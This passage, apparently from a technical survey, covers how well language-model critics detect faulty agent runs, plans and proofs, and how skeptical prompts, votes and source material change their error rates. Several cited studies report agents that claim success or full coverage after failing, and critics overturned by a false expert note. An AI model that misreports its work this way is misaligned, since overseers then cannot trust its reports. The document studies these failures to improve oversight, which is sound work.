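Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model given the same step-checking prompt, rejected 297 of the 300 faulty runs and all 100 clean ones. Its catch rate of 99% is higher than the larger critic's 86%, but its discrimination is about −1 point. Its answers still contained some information about the faults, because in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it rejected, it named the step that Mohammadi had changed. Always guessing the same step would have been right in at most a third of those runs. Because the test used only one prompt, it can't show whether the model or the prompt caused the useless verdicts.

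Mohammadi also tried taking the majority of three verdicts from the larger model. This took about 30 seconds per run instead of 10 and improved nothing. The catch rate was 84% instead of 86%, and the majority vote rejected one clean run. It missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and all three verdicts were wrong in 32 of those.

### Planted faults and natural ones

The perfect scores on planted faults did not carry over to natural ones. Mohammadi ran Qwen2.5 14B as the agent in 60 cases and used a program to check its runs against the procedure. The program found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking critic caught 6 of the 13 and rejected 4 of the other 47 runs. The reply-only critic caught 11 and rejected 18. Discrimination was about 38 points for the step-checking critic and 46 for the reply-only one.

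These numbers are too small to show that reading only the reply is better. The program also can't detect wrong tool choices or invented promises, so some of the rejections counted as false may have been correct. In all seven misses, the agent looked up the order, skipped other necessary steps, and then sent a reply that sounded like a resolution. The planted early stops were much easier to catch because they ended with a message saying that the agent was still looking into the case.

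Tests with planted faults measure what a critic can detect, but they don't measure how well it will do on the failures it meets in practice. Mohammadi's runs were also short, each planted fault involved a single change, and both models were small and old. Only the zero for critics that read just the reply applies to every model, because it follows from what the critic reads.

### Agents that report success after failing

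An agent's final reply is good evidence only if the agent describes its work accurately. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this on twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. The agents had to review every file in a folder, for example to audit a billing service for security problems, and report how much they had covered. In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), they didn't open every file, though the models could handle that much text.

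The agent claimed to have read everything in 53% of these incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in only 20%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

A program can check this kind of claim. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output. They then gave a critic, Claude Opus 4.8, the agent's report and a list of which files the agent had and hadn't opened, but not the record of the run. The critic only had to compare the report with the list, rather than search a long record for something that wasn't there.

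In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied what he calls false success, where an agent says it has completed a task but the state of the environment shows otherwise. One set of runs came from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service and checks the final database. Eight families of models produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. False success accounted for 45% of the failures in airline tasks and about 47% in retail, but 3% in telecom. The simulated telecom customer can check whether the problem is fixed, which may discourage false claims, but one domain with 15 false successes isn't enough evidence to establish this. Across models, the rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

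The other set came from AppWorld, where older models such as GPT-4o operate simulated personal apps and record in a database whether they succeeded. The agents recorded success in 76% of the 1,879 failed runs for which they recorded a result. This excludes two types of agent that never report failure.

### Critics and confident endings

Advani then asked five critics to separate false successes from true ones in tau2-bench runs. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached an AUC of 64%, where 50% is chance. Giving it the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't help. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, did no better than the others.

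Advani attributes this to the confident language at the end of false successes. In one test, GPT-4o took 45 runs in which the agent had explicitly admitted failure and rewrote only the last message, to claim success. Two critics, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs. The wording of one message can therefore reverse a verdict, even when the tool calls contradict that message.

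But confident endings can't be the whole explanation. When Advani removed the last message, four of the five critics improved, but by no more than 8 points, and all five remained weak. The critics still had the tool calls and responses, but couldn't tell from these whether the agent had done what the customer needed.

The AppWorld test of critics is much less informative because it included no successful runs, so it couldn't measure whether critics recognise a success. The agent falsely claimed success in 100 runs and admitted failure in the other 100, so the right answer to "did the agent complete its task?" was always no. The best AUC was 54%, which shows that critics couldn't tell false claims from admissions by reading a list of the agent's calls to the apps.

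### A word-counting classifier as the alternative

Advani recommends a simple statistical classifier for finding suspicious runs. It learns from labeled examples which words and word pairs are typical of false success. On tau2-bench tasks held out from training, two versions reached AUCs of 83% and 85%, compared with 64% for the best critic. Each verdict takes about a millisecond.

The comparison favours the classifier, which had trained on many labeled runs from the same domains, whereas the critics had no examples. Telecom also supplied 3,608 of the 8,146 successful runs but only 15 of the 616 false successes, so the classifier could do well partly by learning that telecom vocabulary means success. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail, or the reverse, its AUC was only 67% to 70%.

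Advani also reports that if each method flags 10% of runs for human review, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best critic finds 13%. But judging from the published rates, about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the critic's. If 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can't find more than 22% of them, even when every flag is right. The critic still did little better than random flagging, which would have found 10%, but the real gap between the methods is smaller than the reported one.

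In a business with plenty of labeled runs, the classifier can help decide which runs a person should look at first. Half of the runs it flagged at the 10% level were successful, and it never checks whether the refund arrived.

### The last screen or the whole run

On a phone, the closest equivalent of the final reply is the last screen. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 human-labeled runs of agents on Android phones, about half of them successful. They compared several ways of judging the runs. One shows the critic only the last screen and its list of interface elements. Another shows the actions and up to 48 screenshots, which covers every screenshot in almost all the runs. The table converts their published results into the measures used here.

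| Critic | Last screen: catch rate | Last screen: false rejection | Last screen: discrimination | Whole run: catch rate | Whole run: false rejection | Whole run: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 93% | 38% | 55 points | 86% | 5% | 81 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 15% | 67 points | 85% | 4% | 81 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 31% | 58 points | 86% | 14% | 72 points |
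| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 80% | 17% | 63 points | 78% | 8% | 71 points |
| GLM-4.6V | 87% | 30% | 57 points | 76% | 7% | 69 points |

All five critics did better when they saw the whole run, mainly because they rejected far fewer successful runs. If an agent changes a setting and then returns to the home screen, the last screenshot doesn't show the change, and a cautious critic will reject the run. At the support desk, the missing evidence was proof of a fault. The kind of mistake a critic makes therefore depends partly on whether it lacks proof of success or proof of a fault.

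The instructions differed here too. The whole-run prompt told the critic that an agent may complete the task before its last step and that later actions don't cancel this. That instruction probably explains some of the improvement. A third method, which combined the last screenshot with a written summary of every step, had a discrimination of 67 to 78 points. A text record of the actions may therefore replace many of the screenshots.

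A critic can judge runs more accurately from fewer screenshots at higher resolution. At roughly equal cost, GPT-5-mini judged 91.2% of runs correctly with up to 16 screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution, and 86.6% with up to 192 at a sixty-fourth. Choosing screenshots from moments that seemed important worked no better than spacing them evenly.

Some errors persisted whatever evidence the critic saw. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five existing methods had misjudged. With Qwen2.5-VL, there were 78 such runs, mostly failures that the critics had approved. In 27 of the 78, the agent had violated a condition of the task, such as a requirement to choose the nearest car park, and in another 27 it had done only part of the work. Such mistakes call for telling the critic to check every condition separately, because extra screenshots won't make it apply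 a condition it has overlooked.

### Finding the evidence in a long record

In long runs, the decisive evidence may appear well before the end. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using Claude to annotate each one. The error typically entered about 18% of the way through. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 60 of these the agents either never mentioned the evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

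Claude, which annotated the runs, estimated that an independent critic that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of them, but nobody ran such a critic. The sample contained no successful runs, so it can't show how many of those a critic would have rejected. A critic also needs the user's original request. In ten of the runs, a managing agent garbled the task or replaced it with another one before passing it on, and a critic that received only this version would have checked the work against the wrong task.

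Lù and colleagues tested whether critics should read a long record all at once or search it themselves. People recorded the runs, which have a median of 121 steps. Each person recorded two similar tasks, and the researchers swapped the instructions to create failures. The same recording can therefore be a success with one instruction and a failure with the other, so this design, like Mohammadi's, catches critics that judge a run by its general appearance. The table shows results for the harder part of the benchmark.

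| Critic | All at once: catch rate | All at once: false rejection | All at once: discrimination | Searching: catch rate | Searching: false rejection | Searching: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 44% | 37 points | 90% | 28% | 62 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 30% | 55 points | 90% | 34% | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47% | 14% | 33 points | 71% | 33% | 38 points |
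| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62% | 6% | 55 points | 65% | 25% | 41 points |

Only GPT-5.5 clearly benefited from opening screenshots selectively. GPT-5.4 mini caught many more failures but also rejected many more successes, so it became stricter without getting much better at telling them apart. Qwen got worse, perhaps because it searched badly and missed the proof of success. The differences between models may be partly technical. When the models read everything at once, Gemini and Qwen received screenshots merged four to an image, but GPT-5.5 did not. The researchers also counted missing or malformed answers as errors. Developers would have to test both methods with the model they intend to use.

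### Source material and requirements

Some of the evidence a critic needs isn't in the run. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) kept the critic and its prompt the same and varied only the material that came with the work. In one case, a system had read three passages about building costs and told the user that they didn't contain the price of adding a second floor. The critic approved this cautious answer until it saw the passages, one of which gave a price per square foot. The study covered written answers rather than agent runs, but the same problem arises with an agent that has to follow a company's policy.

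On a large collection of claims with source documents, three critics had a discrimination of 13 to 17 points without the source and 55 to 59 points with it. Access to the source made far more difference than the choice of critic, even though the most expensive critic cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

In another test, giving critics only the 11% of the source most relevant to the answer preserved 98% of the catch rate. Hiding the true source among ten unrelated documents lowered the catch rate by 2 to 5 points, and replacing it with a plausible but wrong document led the critic to report many more errors in correct answers. When critics judged news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the original article removed most of the precision they had gained from the article, probably because they treated harmless differences as errors.

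Kumar and colleagues also separated the effects of the source and the requirements. Showing the critic the source raised the share of errors it found by 32 percentage points. Stating what the answer had to do reduced false complaints the most.

Such complaints do harm when a system acts on them. In one experiment, a model's answers met 84% of the conditions in their instructions. The share fell to 70% after the model revised them using feedback from a critic that hadn't seen the instructions. Simply telling the model to revise raised it to 87%. The feedback did nearly as much damage when the critic saw the user's request but not the conditions. A support agent's critic is in this position if it reads the customer's message but not the refund procedure.

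## Whether to tell the critic to be skeptical

Telling a critic to be skeptical can only change how it uses the information it already has, because the instruction adds no evidence or requirements. The critic may need less doubt to reject something, or it may get better at telling flawed work from correct work. These changes are easy to confuse because both can raise the share of flawed work it catches.

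### Threshold and separation

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a person's ability to tell two cases apart from their tendency to favor one answer. In this model, a critic gives each plan a suspicion score and rejects every plan that scores above a threshold. The model also treats the scores of correct plans and flawed plans as two bell curves, with a higher average for flawed plans. The separation is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

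Suppose correct plans score 0 on average and flawed plans score 1, a difference of one standard deviation. The table shows what happens when only the threshold moves.

| Critic | Threshold | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | 16% | 2% | 14 points |
| Neutral | 1 | 50% | 16% | 34 points |
| In between | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| Skeptical | 0 | 84% | 50% | 34 points |
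| Very skeptical | −1 | 98% | 84% | 14 points |

Switching from the neutral critic to the skeptical one raises both the catch rate and the false rejection rate by 34 points, so discrimination stays the same. A threshold halfway between the two does slightly better. The lenient critic would improve the most, because a neutral threshold would raise its discrimination from 14 to 34 points. Telling a critic to be skeptical can therefore help if it approves nearly everything, but can only do harm if it already rejects nearly everything, as GPT-4 did on Mystery Blocksworld.

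A critic that judged better would have a larger separation. With a separation of two standard deviations and the threshold halfway between the averages, it would catch 84% of the flawed plans and reject 16% of the correct ones, for a discrimination of 68 points. A critic with a separation of one standard deviation could not reach 68 points at any threshold.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models decide to act, gives the standard formulas for both quantities. For a critic they become:

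separation = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The formula measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages, so the threshold is positive for a lenient critic and negative for a strict one. The neutral critic's threshold is 0.5 and the skeptical critic's is −0.5. Both have a separation of 1.

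Discrimination in the table ranges from 14 to 38 points, although the separation is the same throughout. If a new prompt raises discrimination, the critic has become more useful, but it may not have become a better judge. Testing that requires comparing the separation, or the AUC, which would be 76% for all five critics. The formulas are unreliable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%, because a few more or fewer errors then change the result substantially.

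### What a biased prompt changes

Telling a critic to expect errors is much like telling it that errors are common. If an ideal judge hears that 80% of the items are flawed, instead of 20%, it should raise its prior odds that an item is flawed from 1:4 to 4:1. This multiplies the odds for every item by 16, so the judge rejects more items but still ranks them in the same order and separates flawed items from sound ones equally well.

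*Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether language models behave like this when they judge texts. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers left room for a shift in either direction, prompts designed to bias the answers moved the threshold reliably in all 14 and changed the separation in only 3. Across all 72 comparisons, the separation changed measurably in 28, but not in a consistent direction. Models trained only to predict text also reacted too weakly to the stated share, shifting by 6% to 51% of the ideal amount.

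Other parts of a prompt can move the threshold without any instruction to be strict or lenient. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three models check step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. In some tests, the models first saw a completed check and repair of a different solution earlier in the conversation. This lowered the false rejection rate by 2.8 to 11.5 points compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, for every model and all five wordings of the task. The threshold moved each time. The researchers found no reliable change in separation, but their test for that was only half as sensitive as their test for the threshold.

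An explicit instruction to be lenient lowered one of those models' false rejections by only 1.8 points, within the margin of error, whereas the earlier repair lowered them by 3.6. The wording of an instruction may therefore matter less than the rest of the conversation. A critic that keeps its earlier rounds in context while a planner revises a plan could become more lenient without anyone intending it.

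The threshold can also move the other way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. They warned the models that the assistant was sometimes wrong and told them to verify its claims. They varied only how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its own recommendation. When it didn't describe any checking, the models caught 99% of the bad recommendations and rejected 39% of the good ones. When it gave the most elaborate account of its checking, they caught practically all the bad ones but rejected 60% of the good ones.

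Discrimination fell from 60 to 40 points, but the estimated separation barely changed. The critics already caught almost every flaw, so becoming stricter could only make them produce more false rejections. The effect came mostly from three open-weight models, while the two Claude Opus models changed much less. Telling a critic to be skeptical could do the same kind of damage if it already catches nearly every flaw.

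### The missing direct test

The obvious experiment would give one critic the same plans or agent runs under a neutral and a skeptical prompt, without a validator, and report both error rates. Advani ran part of this experiment on the customer-service runs from tau2-bench. Advani gave the critic three prompts: a neutral question about whether the agent had completed the user's task, a skeptical instruction to be cautious because agents sometimes claim to have finished without carrying out the required actions, and a version of the question cut to two words.

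Advani reports that no combination of critic, prompt and wording exceeded an AUC of 65%, but gives no separate results for the three wordings. The skeptical wording therefore did not turn a poor critic into a good one. It may have changed how readily the critics rejected work, which AUC doesn't measure, and it may have made them slightly better or worse at telling good work from bad.

A checklist did no better. It told the critic to verify that the agent had made all the necessary tool calls, that the tools had reported success, that the actions matched the request, that the agent had obtained any required confirmation, and that there were no errors or refusals. The five critics' average AUC was 53% with or without the checklist. One critic improved by about four points and another fell by about six. The checks were general, so the critic still had to work out which actions each request called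 for.

No published comparison of this kind appears to exist for plans. Sun and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that telling critics of computer-use agents to verify completion explicitly might help more than combining several critics. Their reason is that two thirds of the errors were approvals of unfinished work. The other evidence on skeptical wording comes from different checking tasks, such as grading proofs and proofreading, or from critics that had tools, so it may not apply to a critic that only reads.

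### Asking a model to find problems

Asking a model to find problems with its own answers can make them worse, as Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then try to improve it. GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round.

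The request implies that problems exist. When 95.5% of the answers are already right, the model can fix at most 4.5% of them and could spoil the rest. The experiment measured only the final answers, so it doesn't give a catch rate or a false rejection rate. Both models are also very old.

*Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports both rates for newer models on a different task. The models answered questions about images of documents. Of these questions, 1,600 had a planted flaw, such as a false premise or a missing figure, and 200 were valid. A model had to notice when it could not properly answer a question, and refusing to answer a valid one counted as a false rejection.

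The researchers compared no instruction, an instruction to first verify that the task could be completed, and a milder instruction to verify if needed. Each pair of percentages in the table is the catch rate followed by the false rejection rate. The discrimination figures use the unrounded rates.

| Model | No instruction | Discrimination | Verify first | Discrimination | Verify if needed | Discrimination |
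|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33% / 17% | 16 | 62% / 80% | −18 | 81% / 20% | 62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with thinking | 24% / 5% | 19 | 88% / 60% | 28 | 78% / 15% | 63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% / 5% | 17 | 76% / 19% | 57 | 61% / 3% | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 21% / 1% | 21 | 81% / 16% | 66 | 61% / 3% | 59 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 28% / 1% | 28 | 86% / 13% | 73 | 67% / 2% | 65 |

Without an instruction, all five models accepted most of the flawed questions, like the lenient critic in the first table. The milder instruction greatly improved them all. The stronger wording raised discrimination by another seven or eight points for GPT-4o and Qwen, made no real difference for Llama, and lowered it sharply for the two Gemini models. With that wording, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected a larger share of the valid questions than of the flawed ones.

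For GPT-4o, the gain from the stronger instruction came almost entirely from a change of threshold. Its discrimination rose from 21 to 66 points, but the formula gives a separation of about 1.8 before and 1.9 after. The separation was about 2.2 with the milder instruction, though with only 200 valid questions that difference could be due to chance. The model could already tell many flawed questions from valid ones, but it rarely refused to answer until the prompt raised the possibility.

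### Strict personas and proof graders

The effect of wording on a critic also depends on the model. *SLMJury* (2026) gave small models six personas for judging solutions, including a strict one and a lenient one. The strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's score by 11.9% when the model had a large reasoning budget, because its reasoning led it to abandon correct verdicts. The same persona made almost no difference when the model could give only a quick verdict. The best judges hardly changed with any persona, and Qwen3-14B's scores varied by only 0.08%.

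Llama 3.1 8B did 10.2% worse with the lenient persona, as it began to accept wrong solutions that had plausible reasoning. In Mohammadi's support-desk experiment, the same model was given a step-checking prompt and rejected every clean run. A model can therefore be too lenient with one prompt and too strict with another, so copying a skeptical instruction from one task to the next is risky.

The most detailed test of telling a critic to be skeptical used mathematical proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge olympiad-level proofs that human experts had already graded. A strict prompt that told the models to evaluate every step nearly eliminated false acceptances for most of them. But it also made them reject correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by 27.3%.

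A critic that rejects a flawed proof may not have found the flaw. The researchers therefore annotated the errors in 140 flawed proofs and searched for prompts that would help a smaller model, GPT-OSS-120B, find them. The search produced 12 prompts. The strictest, "Extreme Skeptic", told the critic to assume that the proof was incorrect and to reject it if it doubted any step. With this prompt, the model found the annotated error in 108 of the 140 proofs (77%).

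This kind of suspicion did help the model find real errors. On a larger set of 1,000 proofs, the standard prompt accepted more flawed proofs than any other. In general, the stricter prompts accepted fewer flawed proofs but rejected more correct ones, and the error-hunting prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Naik and colleagues concluded that these prompts were too strict to use on their own.

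They then searched for prompts again, this time aiming for high balanced accuracy. The new set still included a skeptical prompt, but with a different rule for rejection. Under this prompt, the critic had to try hard to find a real flaw, ignore trivial gaps, and reject the proof only for a specific flaw. If it found none, it had to approve. The researchers used this prompt together with several others, so its contribution is unknown.

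### Stating that there is an error

Some skeptical prompts state that the work contains an error. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, compared "Does this text have errors?" with "This text has errors—find them." Six models proofread 123 short passages. Only two, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, reported significantly more errors when told the text had them, each by about 0.6 per passage.

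This small effect is not evidence about false rejections, because every passage contained between three and seven errors. The assertion was therefore always true, and nobody tested how many errors the models would report in a text that had none.

Telling the models how many errors a passage contained had a much stronger effect. The researcher gave them a number that was either two too high or two too low. Going from the lower number to the higher one, a difference of four, raised the count reported by the GPT and Claude models by 3.3 to 3.7, while the two Gemini models barely reacted. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when asked neutrally. When told there were six, it listed the same one and invented five others.

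A false assertion can also mislead a critic that has looked at the evidence itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four critics the records of agent runs and tools for inspecting the results, such as running code or querying a database. They then added one sentence to the prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run. The expert's supposed verdict was always the opposite of the one the critic had reached without the added sentence.

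The note overturned up to 40% of a critic's correct verdicts, depending on the critic and the type of task. In one run, the agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The critic confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but deferred to the expert and marked the run as failed. In 67% and 75% of the verdicts that the note overturned, the two Claude critics likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. Even a remark from someone who admitted only skimming the run overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

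Brown and colleagues also varied the wording of the note in a test where the critic had to mark which kinds of error a failed run contained. Telling the critic that a certain error was present changed its answers far more than asking it to check for that error. A note that mentioned a source without asserting anything had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. Asking the critic to check is therefore the safer way to make it skeptical, since it gives the critic no verdict to agree with.

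False reports of failure misled the critics more than false reports of success did on four of the five sets of tasks. Critics often approve too much without outside influence, but these critics were easier to persuade to reject good work than to approve bad work.

### Defining the errors

What a prompt says about the errors may matter more than how suspicious it sounds. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted an error in step-by-step explanations of moral judgments about pictures by deleting a necessary step, introducing a contradiction, or adding a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text. A model then judged the flawed and the clean explanations with three different prompts.

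The general prompt asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Another prompt defined the three kinds of error and asked which, if any, was present. The omission prompt also told the critic to check whether a premise needed for the conclusion was missing.

| Prompt | Clean explanations rejected | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught | Discrimination on omissions |
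|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% | 11 points |
| Definitions of the errors | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% | 59 points |
| Definitions and a search for omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% | 40 points |

Defining the errors raised the catch rate for omissions by 48 points and left the false rejection rate unchanged. Changing only the threshold would have moved both rates. The separation for omissions, calculated with the formula, rose from about 0.35 to 1.65.

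Telling the critic to look for omissions caught another 11% of the omissions, but it also raised false rejections from 20% to 50%. A critic could have done better by lowering its threshold for rejecting explanations. A critic with a separation of 1.65 that rejects half of the clean explanations should catch about 95% of the omissions, but this one caught 90%. It also got worse at catching the other two kinds of error, probably because it focused so heavily on missing premises.

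Park and colleagues knew which errors they had planted, and their definitions matched those errors exactly. Developers rarely have this advantage, and Park and colleagues point out that the errors that most need detecting are often ones the developer hasn't anticipated. But when a plan has written rules, or an agent has to follow a company procedure, the rules define most of the possible errors in advance.

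### Rejecting when any vote rejects

A developer can also make a system more skeptical without changing the prompt, by asking the critic several times and rejecting the work if any verdict is a rejection. If the verdicts are independent and each is a rejection with probability *r*, the probability of at least one rejection in *k* verdicts is 1 − (1 − r)^k, the same formula as for repeated attempts in a loop.

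Suppose one vote catches 50% of the flawed plans and rejects 10% of the correct ones. The table compares ways of combining independent votes.

| Rule | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Majority of three | 50% | 2.8% | 47 points |
| Any of three rejects | 87.5% | 27.1% | 60 points |
| Any of five rejects | 96.9% | 41.0% | 56 points |
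| Any of ten rejects | 99.9% | 65.1% | 35 points |

Three votes do better than one because each independent vote adds information, so the system gets better at separating good work from bad as well as stricter. Beyond three votes, false rejections grow faster than correct ones, and with ten votes the system does worse than a single critic.

But several verdicts from the same model are not independent. In the worst case, the critic always catches the same half of the flawed plans and misses the rest, while its false rejections are random. With three votes, it would still catch only 50% of the flawed plans but would reject 27.1% of the correct ones, so discrimination would fall from 40 to 23 points. If the false rejections were also the same every time, the extra votes would change nothing.

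Park and colleagues measured how often a critic repeats its misses by asking it five times about each of 50 explanations with a missing step. On average, one call correctly identified 28.4% of the omissions. If the misses were independent, five calls would have identified 81% at least once, but they identified only 42%. The critic missed the other 58% all five times. The paper doesn't report how repeated calls affected clean explanations, so the net effect of rejecting an explanation whenever any call does is unknown.

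Stronger critics may be even more likely to give the same answer when asked again. Chen and colleagues asked each model three times about every restaurant recommendation. The two Claude Opus models changed their decision in only about 1% of cases, compared with 16.8% for MiniMax M2.5. Taking three votes from a model this consistent costs three times as much as taking one and produces nearly the same result.

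Votes vary more when they come from different prompts. In the experiment by Naik and colleagues, the "Extreme Skeptic" prompt found 108 of the 140 annotated errors on its own, while the 12 error-hunting prompts found 137 between them. Rejecting a proof whenever any prompt rejected it would still have worked poorly. If each of the 12 prompts independently rejected 10% of the correct proofs, this rule would reject 72% of them, and some of the real prompts rejected far more than 10%.

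The researchers instead chose a rule by testing it on graded proofs. Their final system makes 12 calls with eight different prompts and approves a proof if at least eight calls approve. On the set of 1,000 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B with this system rejected 86% of the flawed proofs and 14% of the correct ones. Running the best single prompt 12 times did worse, even though the researchers picked its most favourable cut-off afterwards. Merging all the prompts into one long prompt also did worse, performing about as well as the ordinary prompt.

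The any-reject rule has worked for plans in one case. Bohnet and colleagues' two-vote rule, which required both critiques to approve, did as well on Blocksworld as a majority vote of five. That critic seldom rejected valid plans, so the stricter rule rejected few more of them. A critic with a false rejection rate of 20% would reject up to 36% of valid plans under the same rule.

### General doubt or a named fault

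The instructions "be skeptical" and "reject if you have any doubt" don't specify what would justify a rejection. An alternative is to have the critic name the step that fails and the condition it violates, and approve the plan if there is no such step. Both kinds of instruction make the critic look for faults, but the second rules out rejections based only on vague doubt.

Two of the 12 proof-checking prompts show the difference most clearly. "Extreme Skeptic" told the critic to treat any doubt as grounds for rejection. "False Lemma Verifier" told it to find every intermediate claim stated in the proof, try to disprove each with a simple counterexample, and quote any false claim along with its counterexample. With the second prompt, the critic very rarely rejected correct proofs but missed many errors, partly because a proof can fail without a false intermediate claim. The prompt covers one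 kind of fault well, but a critic would need similar instructions for the others.

Labelling each review with the restaurant it described removed many of the false rejections in the restaurant study. In about half of the remaining ones, the critic had no evidence of a fault but rejected the recommendation because no review confirmed that it met one of the user's criteria. Telling a critic to refuse approval by default would encourage this mistake. Rejecting for lack of confirmation is sometimes right, for instance when a procedure requires a check and the record doesn't contain one. In that case, the critic can cite the missing check as the violated condition.

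A critic told to look for one particular fault still needs a precise definition of it. Almost any explanation leaves some premise unstated, so a critic told to look for missing premises will find them in good explanations too. Proofs have the same problem, because mathematicians leave out steps they expect readers to fill in. This may be why strict step-by-step grading wrongly rejected so many proofs, while checking each action worked well in Blocksworld, where a precondition either holds or doesn't and a plan must include every action.

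The evidence favours specific checks over general doubt, but it is indirect. Defining the errors improved separation in Park and colleagues' test, and telling the critic to check each action against the rules improved the Blocksworld loop without telling it to expect errors. In Mohammadi's support-desk test, checking each step against the procedure caught more faults without increasing false rejections. The evidence for general doubt mainly shows that it moves the critic's threshold. Nobody has compared the two kinds of instruction on the same plans with the same critic, and none of these studies tests the demand to name a fault separately from the instructions that came with it.

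A critic can also invent the fault it names. Some of the wrong verdicts in the study by Brown and colleagues came with fabricated evidence, and GPT-4 often gave false reasons for rejecting Blocksworld plans. But someone can check a named fault separately. For the flawed three-block plan, a useful rejection would be that the hand cannot pick up B at step 5 because step 4 put A on it. A person, or a second call that sees only the rules and those two steps, can confirm this quickly. If the critic writes only that the plan seems unreliable, the person or second call has to check the whole plan again.

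## Testing a critic and deciding what its verdict may trigger

Published error rates are a poor guide to a critic's performance on a new task, because small changes can affect them greatly. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models as critics of references in scientific papers, some genuine and others fabricated or altered. Rewording the prompt changed a single model's false rejection rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly rejected 7% of the genuine references in May 2026 and 15% in September, which the researchers attributed to drift in the hosted service. Developers therefore need to test the exact critic they plan to use on the kind of work it will judge, and repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

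### A paired test

1. Collect good runs, and confirm that they are good.
2. Copy each run and make one realistic fault in the copy.
3. Have the critic judge every run separately, in random order, with the prompt it will use in practice.
4. Report the catch rate and the false rejection rate together, overall and for each kind of fault.
5. Add natural runs, both failed and successful, that people have labeled.

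Ghafouri applied the first four steps to six critics in a simulated hospital record system, where agents look up laboratory results and order drugs and tests. A run counted as good only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter program that checked each step. Ghafouri needed the stricter program because the grader had accepted nine runs in which the agent rightly ordered nothing but never looked up the laboratory result that justified that decision. If such runs are counted as good, a critic that correctly rejects them is marked wrong.

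A realistic fault has to change everything it would change in practice. When Ghafouri altered a dose that the final answer mentioned, the answer changed too. Mohammadi kept the original replies in the support-desk test, so in 75 of the 300 faulty runs the agent paid out one amount and told the customer another. A real agent on the same desk stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. The mismatch therefore gave the critic that read the steps a clue it would seldom get in practice.

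Ghafouri also made 60 copies with harmless edits, such as reordered fields. A critic that rejects these copies more often than the originals is reacting to signs of editing, but in this test the edits made little difference to the rejection rate.

The critic should judge each copy separately because in use it will judge one run at a time. If it were given the copies together, it would only have to find the difference between them.

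Results for each kind of fault matter because an average can hide a dangerous gap. With the full record, Ghafouri's critics averaged 75 points of discrimination. The average was 83 to 93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, but only 45 for misreported laboratory values. One critic, MedGemma 27B, also approved four of the nine runs in which the agent ordered ten times the correct dose.

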